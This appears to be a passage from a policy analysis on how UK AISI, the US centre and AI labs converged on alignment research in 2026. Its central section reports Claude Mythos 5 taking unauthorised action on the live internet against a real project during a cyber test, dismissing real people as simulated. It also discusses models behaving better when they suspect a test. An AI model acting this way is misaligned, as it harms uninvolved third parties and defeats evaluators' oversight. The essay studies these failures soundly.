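Academics, including Osborne and Barez (2026) in *Flying blind into the AI age*, have also asked for better measurement. One reason is that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that proposals for outsiders to verify labs' safety claims are premature, because the labs don't yet make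 claims precise enough to verify.

### Two investigations of the same incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity test in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the evaluation. The institute found no real-world harm. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's alignment.

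The UK AI Security Institute's first report, *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing*, described the incident. Institute staff ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%.

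In October the two sides asked similar questions. Anthropic's researchers studied one transcript in depth and the other eight more briefly to learn what the behaviour revealed about the model's alignment. The AI Security Institute's researchers wanted to know why the model had acted as it did and what other evaluators should learn from it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that better containment wasn't enough, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision and need to know when the models will exceed their limits.

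In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation, observed what models did in it, and asked them about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Mythos 5 did this most, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

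This makes monitoring harder, because somebody reading the model's reasoning would see an apparently innocent mistake and might not count it as misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that analyses by Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models compared, and newer models to be far less so. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, but UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test.

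eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that, in an earlier Anthropic assessment, the share of simulated runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Mythos 5.1. This drop is hard to interpret because a model that behaves better only when it suspects a test can have the same overall rate as one that is safer in general. Suppose the newer model suspects a test in 60% of runs and does no harm in those, but does harm in 75% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.4 × 75%, or 30%. A model that does harm in 30% of runs whether or not it suspects a test has the same rate. In real use, the first model would be almost as dangerous as Mythos 5, while the second would be much safer.

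Each side also had a reason to prefer its own account. A developer would like its training to get the credit, and an institute that left internet access on might prefer to look for the cause in the model. XenoSpectrum reports that some versions of the challenge also contained a mistake, because the instructions prohibited using a network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to use it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. An independent review by METR should help. It is still encouraging that a government and a company could study the same failure, agree on most of what happened and disagree publicly about the rest.

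### Research agreements and shared methods

Agreements between governments and labs have gradually expanded from testing to research. The American institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, already allowed for joint research on evaluating models and reducing their risks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind and UK AISI signed a memorandum of understanding on safety research, under which Google DeepMind would share models, data and ideas, and the two would publish together. The topics included how to monitor a model's reasoning, which labs had studied for years. They also included AI's effects on wellbeing and the economy, which are closer to UK AISI's work on society.

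These agreements are voluntary and depend on politics. The White House request that interrupted British testing in September came less than a year after the memorandum.

Governments and labs also share the idea of a safety case. UK AISI made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces much of this work to two papers that governments and labs both cite. UK AISI's safety case sketches build directly on one of them.

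Feakins and colleagues think that governments and labs have both misunderstood safety cases, the method they borrowed. Engineers base their case for an aircraft's safety on decisions made throughout its design, not just on test results, and they keep updating it until the aircraft is retired. AI safety cases mostly start once a model exists and argue that testers found nothing too dangerous in it. A better safety case might begin before training, with developers assessing whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. If this criticism is right, governments and labs have partly converged on a mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the method works.

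### Where they still differ

The American centre still concentrates on uplift studies, standards and attacks on agents. Other parts of the US government have moved closer to the labs' topics, but mainly so that the armed forces can rely on AI. AI Forge's challenges, for example, cover interpretability and control.

The labs and UK AISI differ most in how they see automating research. OpenAI wants an automated researcher to help it solve alignment, whereas UK AISI studies such automation mainly as a risk. Automation is already well under way. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains that "led" means the AI did the work with only high-level supervision. According to Faisal, UK AISI's letter also mentioned that OpenAI valued its use of research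 agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

The labs share some of the institute's concern. Wheatley reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a temporary pause in developing new frontier models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". UK AISI uses language models to automate some of its own safety research. Both sides therefore see the danger and the usefulness of automation, but the labs also have to sell products and compete with rivals.

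### What caused the changes

*Incidents* explain much of what labs did after July 2026. The reports, transcript searches and new framework appeared within two months of the first disclosures, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. An incident also directly prompted UK AISI's October analysis. But the institute planned its work on safety cases in August 2024 and had an alignment programme by May 2025, so the incidents of 2026 can't have started its move towards alignment.

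*Staff movement* fits those dates better. Geoffrey Irving, who came to the institute from Google DeepMind, co-wrote the 2018 paper that proposed debate, the first topic on the alignment team's 2025 agenda. His co-authors were Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Christiano went on to lead AI safety at the American centre, but the centre still had no alignment team in 2026. Hiring an alignment researcher seems to influence an institute's agenda only if its mandate allows such work.

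After Irving left in June 2026, the institute continued to publish on alignment, including the October investigation, but this work was experimental. It is too early to tell whether its theoretical research will continue without the people who started it.

*Shared funding* began in July 2025, when companies first contributed to the Alignment Project. OpenAI joined later. The institute had an alignment programme before this funding began, and the money let more people work on problems the institute had already chosen. The funding may also have made both sides more familiar with each other's work, but it probably didn't change either side's priorities much.

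More capable models are the most convincing general cause, because they affected everyone. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that UK AISI found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At that rate the tasks become more than five times as long each year, up from almost three times. METR has estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

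As models do longer tasks on their own, testing for misuse becomes harder to distinguish from studying alignment. A model that can only answer questions about hacking may help a criminal but can't attack anyone by itself, while one that can carry out a whole attack may also exceed its instructions during the test, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic found much the same combination in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model to be the best-aligned it had released so far, but the model's greater abilities also made it better at working around restrictions.

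Improvements in model capability can't fully explain how government priorities changed, because the American centre tested many of the same models as UK AISI and responded differently. Both governments became more worried as the models improved. UK AISI could respond with alignment research because it had alignment specialists, money and a broad remit. The American centre had less money, and its assignments did not include an alignment programme.
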